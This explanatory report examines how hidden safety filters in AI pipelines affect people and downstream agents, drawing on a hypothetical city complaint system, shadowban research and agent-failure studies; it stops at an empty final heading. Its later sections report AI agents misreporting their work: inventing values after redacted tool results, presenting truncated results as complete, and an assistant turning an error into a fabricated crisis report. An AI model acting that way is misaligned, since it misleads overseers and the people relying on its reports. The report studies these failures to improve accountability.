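# Accountability for hidden filtering decisions in automated AI pipelines

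## Where filters act in an AI pipeline and when their decisions are hidden

An AI pipeline is a series of automated steps, each of which works on the previous step's output. Companies and public bodies use pipelines to sort mail, search documents, answer questions and write code. Many pipelines now contain an agent, an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or database, and acting on the results. Most also contain filters. A filter is any step that inspects content for safety or policy reasons and can stop or change it. Examples include spam checks and scans for instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page to mislead the agent.

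The filters in a pipeline usually come from two organisations. The provider supplies the model with built-in filters, and the operator, which builds and runs the pipeline on that model, often adds its own. A filter's action is silent when nobody tells the people or programs it affects. Silent filtering can keep an attacker from learning how to get round the filter, but it also gives a person whose harmless message was filtered out no reason to suspect it.

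### A city's complaint system

A hypothetical city receives 100,000 messages a month from residents about potholes, noise, missed rubbish collections and planning applications. That volume is realistic for a large city. Medel (2026), in *More than 2,000 calls a day*, described San Antonio, Texas's 311 line for non-emergency city services, whose daily calls add up to some 60,000 a month. Parts of an AI pipeline for handling such messages also exist. Dutch municipalities use a machine-learning model to sort residents' reports by category and department, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register. Amsterdam's AI Lab has explored an agent that looks up information and answers the simple reports, since 25–30% of them need no further action, according to the City of Amsterdam's *Actively providing relevant information to citizens reporting issues in public spaces*.

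In the invented city, a message takes this route:

1. A filter checks the incoming message and its attachments for spam, threats, personal data and attempts to manipulate the agent.
2. The agent reads what got through, searches bylaws, past cases and the web, and calls tools such as the permit database.
3. Another filter checks the retrieved documents and tool results before the agent reads them.
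4. The agent routes the case to a department and drafts a reply.
5. An output filter checks the draft before it goes to a case officer or straight to the resident.

Commercial products, which usually call their filters "guardrails", have much the same layout. Microsoft lets operators of agents scan the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists a separate stage for retrieved documents. A filter does not necessarily run at every available point. Microsoft's product scans tool calls and tool responses only if the operator configures those points, and a guardrail on the agent fully overrides the guardrail on the underlying model. A city that set a strict violence filter on its model and then gave the agent a separate guardrail could easily be wrong about what the software checks.

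The provider's own filters span these stages. The AI company Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to its models Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks review everything the model reads, including memory, web search results, files, and content from connectors, which link the model to outside services. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. Anthropic gives the same warning for two other models in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

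Suppose a resident complains that a neighbour sprays weedkiller beside a playground. The agent looks up the product and opens a safety sheet full of toxicology. Anthropic lists toxicology among the fields where its Fable 5 checks catch a large fraction of requests, because the same knowledge can be used for research or harm. The safety sheet could therefore get the complaint blocked. Rewording the complaint would not help, because the resident did not write the text that caused the block. Anthropic also warns that the same safeguards may act again while the original request remains in the conversation.

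### Scores and thresholds

The simplest filters look for words on a list. Most newer ones use a classifier, a model that scores content for a category such as spam or cyber misuse, often on a scale from 0 to 1. Somebody chooses a threshold, and the filter acts when the score passes it. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.51 and another 0.99. At a threshold of 0.5 both go to the spam folder, but at 0.95 only the second does.

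A false positive is harmless content that the filter treats as harmful, such as a furious but lawful complaint classified as a threat. A false negative is harmful content that the filter lets through. Raising the threshold generally produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. Precision is the share of filtered items that are harmful. If a filter stops four messages and three are real threats, its precision is 75%. Google cautions against a threshold of 0.5 when one kind of error is more serious than the other or when the harmful class is rare. Real threats are so rare in a city's mail that even a fairly accurate filter stops mostly harmless messages.

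Thresholds do not carry over from one product to another. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a paper on filters for groups of agents, compared several existing tools. In its set-up, one tool blocked at a score of 0.9 and another counted anything from 0.5 upwards as unsafe, but the scores came from different models and measured different things. Named settings can be more misleading, because the same word can have nearly opposite meanings. In Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, "high" means that the filter flags only near-certain violations. In AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "high" filter strength means that the filter blocks even low-confidence matches. Microsoft's levels grade how severe the content is, not how sure the classifier is. An operator who changes suppliers and keeps the setting "high" may turn a lenient filter into a strict one without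 noticing.

Operators also have to choose what happens when the filter breaks. The *MAS-Guard* set-up let one tool's scanner "fail open", so content went through unchecked whenever the scanner failed. A filter that fails closed would stop the content instead, which would look exactly like a block to a resident.

### What a filter can do, and who can see it

Whether a filter's action is hidden depends on the party, since one may see it plainly while another can't see it at all. Four parties matter in the complaint system: the resident who sent the message, the city as operator, the next program in the chain, and whoever reads the result, usually a case officer or the resident again. The table assumes the city has built no extra notices.

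| Action | Sender | Operator | Next program | Reader of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block with an error | A stock message or nothing | An error code or refusal marker, often with a category | An error or an empty response | No result, or a stock message |
| Drop an item | Nothing | A log entry, if logging is on | A shorter list with no visible gap | An answer that looks complete |
| Redact | Nothing, unless the processed text comes back | A record of the match, if the filter returns one | A tag where the words stood, or a seamless cut | The tag, if it survives into the reply |
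| Rewrite | Nothing | Both versions, if the pipeline stores both | Only the new text | Only the new text |
| Fall back to another model | Nothing, unless the city passes it on | The name of the model that answered | The same name, if the code looks for it | An answer that may be less capable |
| Weaken the answer | Nothing | Nothing, if the provider sends no signal | A normal response | A worse answer |
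| Rank lower | Nothing | The change in rank, if the search step records it | The item far down the list or beyond the cut-off | An answer drawn from other material |

Blocking is the most visible of these, but monitoring can still miss it. When a filter stops a prompt to a hosted agent, the platform returns an HTTP 400 error before the agent runs, according to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*. Web services use HTTP codes to report success or failure, and ordinary monitoring would catch a rise in 400 errors. Anthropic's models, however, return a refusal with code 200, which means success. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, warns that monitoring built on error rates misses these refusals. A city that watched only its error rate could lose hundreds of complaints this way without noticing. With Google Cloud's filter, which returns a verdict, the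 wording the resident sees depends on how the operator designed the application.

Dropping content leaves much less evidence of filtering. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* describes how a retrieval filter can reject a chunk, a passage cut from a longer document, so that the model never receives it. If the filter rejects one of ten passages, the agent works from the other nine, and nothing in that list indicates that one is missing.

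Redaction can leave a visible mark. AWS's masking option replaces personal data with a tag such as {NAME}, so both the next program and a human reader can detect the removal. Other systems rely on a general warning. Toronto tells everyone in advance, on its *311 Toronto* page, that its AI assistant for city services will remove any sensitive data they enter. A resident who reads this knows the filter exists, but not whether it removed a phone number or the address of the pothole they were reporting.

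When a filter rewrites a reply, the case officer who reads it can't tell that an earlier version existed, or whether a warning was removed from it. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested a filter that scores a model's output, rewrites it if it fails and scores it again. The process ended in a passing text 96.9% of the time, against 49.1% for blocking the output and trying again from scratch. The rewriting method with the highest pass rate also made the outputs 22.3% less useful by the researchers' measure. Letting the model repair its own text after feedback did not significantly reduce usefulness, and brought 86.6% of outputs up to standard on the qualities that rewriting could fix. An operator therefore has good reason to prefer either method to simply blocking the output.

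A fallback sends the flagged request to a different, usually less capable, model. In Anthropic's own apps, the user gets a notice, and a label on the response shows which model answered. Operators who use the API, the interface for programs, have to set up the fallback themselves, and the response then includes the name of the model that produced it. The resident at the end of the pipeline learns of the switch only if the city tells them.

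Weakening a response is the hardest action to detect, because the response still arrives on time and in the usual form but is worse. According to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions, Claude Fable 5 launched with a safeguard of this kind, which Anthropic replaced with a visible fallback within days in June 2026. Lowering a document's rank is almost as hard to detect. If the agent reads only the top ten search results, a document that the filter moves to fortieth place affects the reply no more than a deleted one, yet anyone who checks the archive will find it. Social media users know a version of this as the shadowban, in which a platform makes a user or post less visible without telling the user.

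A filter can also run without acting on what it detects. In this mode, which AWS calls detect mode and Google Cloud calls "inspect only", the filter reports what it would have caught and lets everything through. This gives operators an easy way to look for false positives before they harm anyone. Google Cloud adds that the mode is useful only if the operator has turned on logging.

### Four questions about any decision

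Accountability for a filter depends on whether people can find out that each decision happened, identify who is responsible for it, check whether it was right, and reverse it. Two real councils failed on these points with filters on incoming mail, where the invented city has its first filter. Both councils' filters were far simpler than a classifier.

Between 2011 and 2017 the Horowhenua District Council in New Zealand kept a list of people whose emails it considered a risk to staff. The mail system diverted their emails to the chief executive, who decided whether to forward them. Five of the people listed complained to the national ombudsman. Three of the five had learned of the diversion only after someone leaked an internal audit report to the media, according to the Office of the Ombudsman's *Investigation into Council’s email quarantining practice* (2018). The council could not produce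 a record of why it had listed three of the five. Checking the decisions afterwards was slow and expensive. A contractor counted 261 diverted emails over 16 months and found no record that 143 of them had been forwarded. The contractor examined 21 emails closely and found that ten had not reached all their intended recipients. The sample is too small to give a rate for the whole period, but the poor state of the archive made a larger one impractical. Two people stayed on the list for more than four years with no sign that anyone reviewed their cases.

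The ombudsman accepted that the chief executive had a duty to protect staff from abuse and found no clear evidence of an attempt to distort or obstruct anyone's correspondence, but still found the practice unreasonable. Horowhenua District Council replaced it with the *Electronic Communications (E-mail Quarantine) Policy*, which added set times for review and a requirement that staff notify the sender.

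Ray Kennedy, a resident of Rochdale, England, emailed the council three times to object to a neighbour's extension. The council's filter blocked two of the emails because they contained the word "erection", an ordinary planning term. The third got through after the council had granted permission, as The Register's *Rochdale man fails to prevent neighbour's erection* (2006) reports. Tech Monitor reported that this email had also missed the legal time limit for objections. The council promised an apology, but its spokesman said that the council had not designed the software and did not control which words it blocked. A city that builds on a provider's model could truthfully say the same about the provider's classifiers. Finding the two lost emails did not help Kennedy, because the decision that depended on them was already final.

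### Why the evidence comes mostly from social media

Platforms have used automated filters for longer, and on more people, than AI pipelines have. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, traced the history in 2026. Early tools included spam filters and keyword lists. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told US senators that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook removed, AI flagged 99% before any human saw it. In 2020 the pandemic left platforms with fewer human moderators, and they relied much more on automation. Researchers have had years to study how the practice has spared some moderators from seeing horrific material and has also removed documentation of human rights abuses.

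Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* that generative AI has repeated many of the harms of social media moderation, but that excessive filtering by AI systems has been studied comparatively little. Every two weeks, they asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat encyclopedia text on 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and the repeated tests revealed changes that no company had announced. For instance, GPT-5 began to refuse text about medication abortion in early September 2025.

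The comparison with shadowbanning is weakest in the middle of a pipeline. Someone who suspects a shadowban can ask friends whether the post still shows up, but the resident with the weedkiller complaint has no similar way to check whether a filter removed a document before the agent read it.

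## What hidden removal does to the people it affects

Many social media users never notice a silent removal, even though they could check for one. Reddit, a site made up of discussion communities run by volunteer moderators, does not automatically tell users when a moderator removes their post. Most communities don't tell them either, and users can still see the post on their own profile page. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) drew random samples of new posts, waited three hours and messaged the people whose posts moderators had removed. Of the 907 people whose answers they used, 41.8% had not noticed the removal until they got the message.

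Some of those people might have found out later, since the survey reached them within a day or so of posting. Only 8.2% of the people contacted filled it in, and they were mostly male and under 25, so the exact percentage may not hold for Reddit as a whole. The study still has an advantage over most surveys on this subject, because Jhaver and colleagues started from posts they knew moderators had removed. Most surveys ask people whether a platform has ever removed something of theirs, so they miss those who answer no because they never noticed.

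About 60% of the Reddit respondents disagreed that the removal was fair, and 24% agreed. In written comments, 37% said they didn't understand the reason, and 18%, including some self-described trolls who had expected it, accepted that the removal was appropriate. Several people minded not being told more than the removal itself. One wrote that the removal was fine but "it's not ok that I didn't get informed". Respondents who had noticed the removal themselves rated it fairer than did those who learned of it from the researchers. This is a correlation, and the people who noticed may have been the ones who received an explanation, which was also associated with higher fairness ratings.

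### Lost reach, income and effort

The neighbourhood network Nextdoor measured lost reach directly in two randomised trials of 100,000 users each, reported in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026). In the second trial, a classifier scored posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them, and Nextdoor hid anything that scored 0.70 or more for toxicity from the feeds of half the users. Views of offensive posts in that half fell by 95%. The first trial reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%, because its filter waited for a member to report a comment, and by then most people had already seen it. A filter that acts before publication, like the first filter in the city's complaint system, therefore deprives the author of nearly the whole audience.

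The trials can't show how that loss affected authors, because Nextdoor randomised the readers. An offensive post disappeared from the same feeds whichever group its author was in.

The best recent evidence on people who earn money from their posts is detailed but comes from a very small study. *Dialing it Back* (Kojah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a diary study with interviews of eight content creators, including pole dancers, plus-size women and LGBTQIA+ people. The creators described losing earnings and doing a good deal of unpaid work to avoid or undo shadowbans. The researchers divide this work into mental and emotional labour, misdirected labour, and labour that creators share with one another. None of it made the creators' incomes secure or ended their uncertainty. A sample of eight is too small to show how common these experiences are, and the creators' accounts can't distinguish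 a shadowban from an ordinary drop in popularity. Part of the harm is that creators can't tell which has happened to them. Kojah and colleagues point out that users who aren't notified may conclude that they simply failed to make an engaging post.

Removal can also waste the effort someone put into a post. Jhaver and colleagues asked people how long they had spent on the removed post, and 31% said less than a minute, while 8% said more than ten. The longer people had spent, the less fair they found the removal and the less likely they thought they were to post there again, though both relationships were weak. One respondent, who is autistic and had asked for advice in a disability community, explained that writing so that others respond well takes her significant effort, and now nobody would see the post or reply to it. Of the people in these studies, she is probably the most like someone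 who writes to a city, because she wanted help more than an audience.

### The explanations people make up

People who are not given a reason for a removal usually come up with their own. Researchers call such informal beliefs about how a system works "folk theories", and they guide what people do even when they are wrong. West (2018), in *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, surveyed 519 users who had experienced content moderation and found that it affected far more than their freedom of expression, including how they felt about the platform. Suzor, West and colleagues (2019), in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?*, analysed 380 responses from moderated users to identify what information they lacked. Because everyone in both samples had experienced moderation and chosen to describe it, the responses help show what people believe but are a poor basis for estimating how many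 believe it.

On Reddit, many people whose political posts disappeared without notice decided the moderators were politically biased. One user who received no notice was sure the moderators had punished him for disagreeing with them. Jhaver and colleagues did not check whether any removal was justified, and they leave open whether these theories are accurate.

A folk theory can lead to self-censorship, since a person who thinks that politics caused the removal may stop writing about politics. There is less evidence for this effect than its prominence in the debate suggests. In the Reddit survey, 34% thought they were unlikely to post in the same community again and 43% thought they were likely to, but these were intentions stated soon after the removal. The intentions did not differ significantly between people who had noticed the removal and people who had not.

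Grüning and Katsaros describe an earlier study of Facebook that did track behaviour. People became less likely to post similar comments after Facebook removed theirs and notified them. When Facebook hid comments without removing them, the researchers found no significant effect, although they measured only two outcomes. This makes sense, because people can't react to filtering they don't know about, or learn the rules from it. But people who suspect a filter start to censor themselves, even if it has never affected their own posts.

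### Suspicion among people who were never filtered

Reddit's administrators shadowban some accounts, which hides those users' posts from everyone else. Users can check whether they are shadowbanned by posting in r/ShadowBan, a little-known community where a bot replies with the account's status. Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, counted 94,173 such checks by 52,539 users over ten years. The user was not shadowbanned in 96.6% of them.

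That figure needs care because Reddit also removes single posts silently, and the bot lists those separately. A user whose account was visible might therefore have been right that something had vanished. When the researchers asked 500 people why they had become suspicious, 10.6% mentioned a removed post. The most common reason related to a ban's effects, given by 16%, was that their posts were getting less response than they expected. People can also post in r/ShadowBan out of curiosity. Even so, thousands of people whose accounts were visible had worried enough to ask.

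Users who have an unusually quiet week can reasonably worry that a platform has hidden their account, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a platform secretly hides one account in 40, and that 95% of hidden accounts and 20% of all others have an unusually quiet week. Out of 1,000 accounts, 25 are hidden, and about 24 of those have a quiet week, along with 195 of the rest. A user who has a quiet week therefore has roughly an 11% chance of being hidden, which is too high to dismiss but far too low to be sure. If the platform told everyone it hid, the other 195 could stop worrying, provided they believed the platform.

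In a national survey of social media users by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit that works on digital rights, 9.2% thought they had been shadowbanned in the past year, according to MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned*. This figure includes both people who knew they had been shadowbanned and people who only suspected it (CDT, 2022). They most often suspected that the reason was their political views (39%) or their positions on social issues (29%), according to Thakur's summary, *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"*. They often felt gaslit by the companies' public denials.

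The 9.2% measures belief, and nobody knows how many of these people were right. Shadowbans certainly exist. Gabriel Nicholas's essay *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem* describes a patent, granted to Facebook in 2015, for showing a blocked comment to its author so that they don't realise it is blocked. It also cites a French study of more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles that found nearly one in 40 shadowbanned. Subtracting that rate from the 9.2% would not give the share of false beliefs, because the 9.2% is a share of American social media users, not of Twitter profiles.

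The usual ways of checking for a shadowban are weak. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites the CDT survey, in which 44% of those who believed they had been shadowbanned had noticed a drop in engagement and 42% had looked for their posts from a second account. The University of Michigan (2024) describes users testing one another's suspicions and reporting back. It also found that many who believed they had been shadowbanned were frustrated and thought worse of the platform.

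Ibrahim and Girmay then tested one such suspicion with far better data than any user has. For most of April 2026, they recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 TikTok videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three political topics. When they compared whole accounts, they found no gap in reach between the sides. One side had appeared to get less reach, and the result had looked overwhelmingly significant, when they treated all 556,946 hourly readings as separate evidence, even though readings of the same video an hour apart are nearly identical. That side had larger accounts, which tend to get fewer views per follower, and on one topic it posted mostly in Arabic. The study rules out moderate or large suppression of the accounts it could compare. It can't rule out a small effect or the demotion of individual videos, and the researchers accept that only TikTok's own logs could separate what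 the platform did from what the audience did. A creator with data from only one account can't prove whether the platform suppressed it.

### Which groups report removals

Some groups report more removals than others. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 US adults whether a platform had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with (*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, 2021). Of all respondents, 29% reported losing content and 12% reported losing an account. Among transgender respondents, 46% had lost content, compared with 26% of cisgender respondents. Conservatives also reported more content removals than political moderates, at 34% against 25%. Black and white respondents did not differ significantly in content removals, but 16% of Black respondents had lost an account, compared with 10% of white respondents.

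The researchers then analysed written answers from 207 people in these three groups and found that groups with similar removal rates could face quite different problems. Conservatives more often described losing misinformation, hate speech or other posts that broke the platform's rules. Transgender people more often described losing posts that followed the rules but that platforms had classed as adult content, including material about surgery. Black respondents more often described losing posts about racism or racial justice.

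These findings depend on what respondents chose to report. The researchers could not confirm any of the removals, and they judged whether a post had broken the rules mostly from the respondent's description. They also deliberately recruited many people from minority groups, so the overall 29% is not an estimate for the US population. The comparison between groups is sounder, but a group that is more alert to removals would report more of them even if platforms treated everyone alike.

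Evidence from inside Meta makes it harder to attribute the whole pattern to alertness. According to the EFF, documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen show that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time.

### From posts to complaints

These researchers all studied people who post on social media. A resident who writes to the invented city differs from them in three ways, each of which changes the likely harm: the resident may not know that an AI system handles the message, has no likes or views to watch, and wants a service.

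When a filter blocks a message to a city, the sender can lose a service rather than an audience, and that harm should be larger. The author of a removed post can often publish it elsewhere, but usually only the city can fix a streetlight or refuse a planning application. In Rochdale, a filter blocked Ray Kennedy's emails, and he lost his say in a decision that nobody could reverse. The size of the loss depends heavily on whether someone else will send the same message. If a filter stops one report of a pothole, another resident will probably report it, but nobody else will send Kennedy's objection. The Rochdale and Horowhenua cases can't show how often a modern classifier would cause such losses.

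Residents should also be much less likely to notice. The two main checks in the CDT survey, falling engagement and a second account, don't help someone waiting for a letter. They see only that nobody has replied, and public bodies are often slow to reply. A resident with an urgent problem, such as a leaking drain, will ring the city within days, but someone who reported a wobbly paving stone out of public spirit may never think of it again. If the filter removed only a document that the agent was going to read, the resident still gets a reply and has no reason to follow up.

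People probably also resent wasting effort on complaints that are filtered out, but these studies didn't measure this. A complaint with dates, photographs and a case number takes longer than the minute that many Reddit posts took, so complainants should mind more if the link between effort and resentment holds for them. They may waste further effort on the wrong remedy. Creators who suspect a filter change their wording or hashtags, but a resident who doesn't suspect one will send the same message again, and the filter is likely to stop it again.

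Residents should censor themselves less, at least while they don't know about the filter, because people can't soften their language to get past a filter they have never heard of. They might instead decide that the city ignores people like them and stop reporting problems, a possibility the platform studies didn't test. That would also be a folk theory, but residents would be blaming the staff instead of the software. In a city that announces its filter, as Toronto does for personal data, residents could start to form theories about which words to avoid, but this is also untested.

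Suspicion should normally be rarer than on social media, but it could spread quickly once the filter became known. After a leak like the one in Horowhenua, anyone whose letter had gone unanswered could reasonably wonder about the filter, including the many whose letters a busy official had left in a pile. They would be in the same position as the social media users with a quiet week. Unlike a social media platform, though, the city deals with a limited number of identifiable messages, so if it has kept the records, it can tell each person what happened to theirs.

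The uneven pattern that Haimson and colleagues found could also appear in complaint systems. A resident who reports racist graffiti or a neighbour's abuse usually has to quote it. A classifier that blocks slurs even when they are quoted would therefore stop complaints from the targets of abuse more often than complaints about parking. Nobody in these studies looked for this effect in a complaint system, but an operator could test for it before launch with a few hundred invented messages.

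City staff are unlikely to notice any of these harms. In both Nextdoor trials, hiding offensive content made no significant difference to how often people visited, what they read or how much they posted. Before the first trial, the average user had seen about two offensive comments in a month, out of some 330 comment views. Removing so little of what people read does not change their habits, and a case officer with hundreds of messages to get through would not notice if three were missing.

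Hidden removal may also harm people who are neither the sender nor the reader. When platforms delete videos of war, victims of the crimes they show may lose evidence, and the EFF quotes a warning from Human Rights Watch that nobody can know how much has been lost. If a filter stops the complaint about weedkiller beside the playground, the resident who wrote it loses a reply, but the children who play there lose more because they may remain exposed to the weedkiller, even though they never wrote to the city.

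## What hidden removal does to the agents that work on the result

A complaint that a filter drops never reaches the city's archive, so it can also mislead an agent that searches the archive later. Suppose the filter on incoming messages drops the complaint about weedkiller beside the playground because the resident attached the product's safety sheet. Three weeks later the parks department asks which playgrounds it should inspect first, and the error grows in four steps:

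1. The agent searches the archive for complaints about this playground. The search reports success and returns two cases, a broken swing and an overflowing bin.
2. The agent notes that nobody has reported a chemical hazard there.
3. The next step in the pipeline ranks playgrounds by risk. It works from the agent's note, not from the archive, and puts this one near the bottom.
4. Another step drafts the monthly report, which states that residents raised no concerns about chemicals at any of the city's playgrounds. A case officer approves it.

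Every step after the filter handled its input sensibly. The false claim appears at step 2, where the agent takes "the archive holds no such complaint" to mean "nobody has complained".

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, call this kind of growth "silent amplification", in which a tool returns part of the information and the agent presents it as all of it. They audited 15 scientific tools that agents use and confirmed 91 silent failures, most often missing data or fields. Their agent generally told the user when a tool failed outright, but it often didn't mention that results might be cut short. They chose tools in which they already suspected faults, so the 91 cases don't show how common such failures are.

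### Why the agent doesn't report the gap

The closest test of what a filter does to an agent comes from Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They asked a model for exact values, such as an account balance, that it could get only from a tool, and then made the tool fail to provide them. None of the model's answers were dishonest when the tool reported an error, compared with 8.1% when it reported success but returned no data, and 45.3% when it reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value.

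"Dishonest" here means that the model gave a value it didn't have or made up a reason for withholding one. It also covers answers that repeated the placeholder as if it were the value. A reader would spot those, so fewer than 45.3% of the answers were convincing inventions. Each figure is based on only 86 questions to one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with simulated tools, but the gap between 0% and 45.3% is far too large to be due to chance.

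Sethi and colleagues also read the standard instructions in nine agent frameworks, the software kits for building agents, and found no guidance on what the model should do when a tool fails. When they added an instruction to start each answer with a line stating whether retrieval had worked, the overall share of dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. An operator could add this instruction in minutes, but it wouldn't help in the playground case, because the two cases that the search returned are genuine and complete, and the agent would correctly state that retrieval had worked.

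### Silent faults in public data services

Ordinary software faults provide better evidence about results that look complete. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs, including databases of genes, proteins and scientific papers. Eleven answered at least one mistake with a normal-looking result and no error. Ten of them ignored a search condition whose name was slightly wrong and counted everything. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. The researchers could test 14 of the APIs for incomplete results, and six returned fewer records than requested, again with no error.

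These faults put an agent in the same position as a hidden safety filter would. The response indicates success, nothing in it marks the problem, and only a further query could reveal it. But nobody built these faults to withhold harmful content, and an ignored search condition returns too much, whereas a filter returns too little. The shortened lists are the closest to a filter that drops documents. The error rates that follow are therefore evidence about how agents treat such results, but they can't be used to predict how often a filter would cause a wrong answer.

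Dip and colleagues measured those rates by building a catalogue of 400 records and asking agents how many met two or three conditions. They made the catalogue return wrong counts and varied how the code around the agent handled the errors.

| What the surrounding code did | Wrong answers, average of seven open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% |
| Warned the agent that the count had failed a check | 70.1% |
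| Gave the warning and allowed the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% (0% to 59%, depending on the model) |
| Withheld the count and accepted only checked ones | 1.7% |

The check behind the last three rows is simple arithmetic. Suppose the city has 500 pothole reports, 120 of them from the north district. If N is the count that a search returns, then

N(potholes in the north) + N(potholes elsewhere) = N(all potholes), or 120 + 380 = 500.

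If the search ignores the district, both counts on the left are 500, and the two sides of the equation don't match. The surrounding code runs these extra searches itself, so the check doesn't depend on the agent suspecting a problem.

Withholding the count prevented wrong answers, but it also reduced correct answers under these faults from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agents mostly replied that the count could not be determined. When the catalogue worked properly, the check did not reduce accuracy. It was weaker on six kinds of fault that the researchers devised after finishing the method, where it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. The check also helped more capable models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna gave wrong counts in 59.0% to 89.4% of faulty runs without it and in at most 1.4% with it.

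But this arithmetic would miss many safety filters. If a filter removed the same 20 northern reports from every search, the three counts would be 100, 380 and 480, which still add up. Dip and colleagues acknowledge that a self-consistent fault passes their count check. To catch such a filter, the city would need a count from before the filter acted. If the archive search found ten documents and the agent received nine, comparing the two numbers would reveal the gap. The weedkiller complaint never entered the archive, so to detect its removal the city would have to compare the archive with the mail server.

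For anyone who plans to rely on notices, the most useful result is that the plain warning failed. The agents noticed it (their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it) but gave the number anyway. In Sethi's experiment, an error message was enough to stop dishonest answers. The results probably differ because Sethi's error came with no value, while Dip's warning came with a plausible one. A filter that drops one document in ten leaves nine for the agent to answer from, so a note about the tenth may well have as little effect as Dip's warning. Neither group tested this with a safety filter.

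### How an error changes as it moves

An early error becomes harder to recognise as later steps build on it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong figures in a pipeline of four agents that extracted numbers from company filings, calculated changes, wrote a report and reviewed it. In one example, an agent calculates a growth rate from an inflated cost figure, and the next agent uses that rate to write a sentence about supply chain problems. GPT-4o, which judged each stage without seeing the filings, detected 72.0% of the wrong figures after the first stage and 50.9% in the final report.

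The researchers also compared the agents' figures with the correct ones, using the same automatic check at different points. Checking only the finished report left 58.4% of the errors in place, only slightly fewer than the 60.7% left with no check. Checking at every handoff left 16.2%, and nearly all the errors it caught were found at the first handoff. Part of this advantage comes from the experiment's design, because no agent remained to correct errors detected at the end. The experiment used older models and tested only financial figures, which are unusually easy to classify as right or wrong.

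For the playground, this suggests checking the search result before the ranking step uses it. Once the monthly report on every playground in the city is written, a reviewer would have to work back through the ranking and the agent's note to find the bad search. Even the earlier check would be harder than Singh and Pawar's, which compared figures that were present in the text, because a dropped complaint leaves no figure to compare.

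Agents also make poor use of evidence they do have. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate the full logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A filter makes matters worse if it removes the document that would have contradicted the error.

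### Silent failures in one production system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner's phone. Wu sorts the failures into five classes by how each one escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Quirks of the live environment | 1, plus several smaller events | Malformed text killed the monitoring script for seven days |
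| B. Wrong design assumptions | 4 | The model left out a line, and users got a separator in place of a title |
| C. Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A used-up quota reached the owner as "502: Bad Gateway", with no cause |
| D. Fabrication from polluted input | 4 | The assistant reported an industry crisis that had not happened |
| E. Skipped steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had scheduled it |

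Wu calls the behaviour in class D "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turns an internal error into a coherent, believable but false statement. The invented crisis began when one malformed character in text from the web cut short a request to a model. The request failed, and a logging mistake saved the error message where the model's findings should have gone. Another model, told to look for trends in those findings, found error codes and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a site that hosts AI models. The owner received it as a routine digest. A filter's stock refusal could cause the same problem if a pipeline saved it where the next step expected a summary.

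Two of the class E incidents are even closer to hidden filtering. In one, the agent unknowingly switched on a mode in which it answered every message with a short acknowledgement code. The gateway that delivered its messages removed that code by design, so the owner received no replies for 13 hours, although every component worked as intended. In the other, backups failed for 60 days because the operating system denied access to the disk. It also blocked several of the tools that the operators used to investigate. Those tools returned empty output, and the operators recorded it as normal in their diagnosis. An agent that gets an empty search result has the same problem if a blocked search looks identical to an empty archive.

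People found about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing something odd, such as a shallow or missing digest. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks kept passing through most of the incidents, partly because Wu did not count a failure as silent if a test caught it at once. A separate review of 15 incidents found that the existing checks could not have fully caught any of them beforehand, but that the checks added afterwards would prevent 13 from recurring.

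All of this evidence comes from one system, and the person who built and runs it wrote the account with help from an AI model that also works on the system. Nobody independent classified the incidents, and the study leaves out failures that nobody had noticed by the time it ended. Wu suggests that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner, who knew what a normal digest looked like and when to expect it. A case officer would probably do worse, because a monthly report with no chemical hazards in it doesn't look wrong.

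### Blocks that the agent can see

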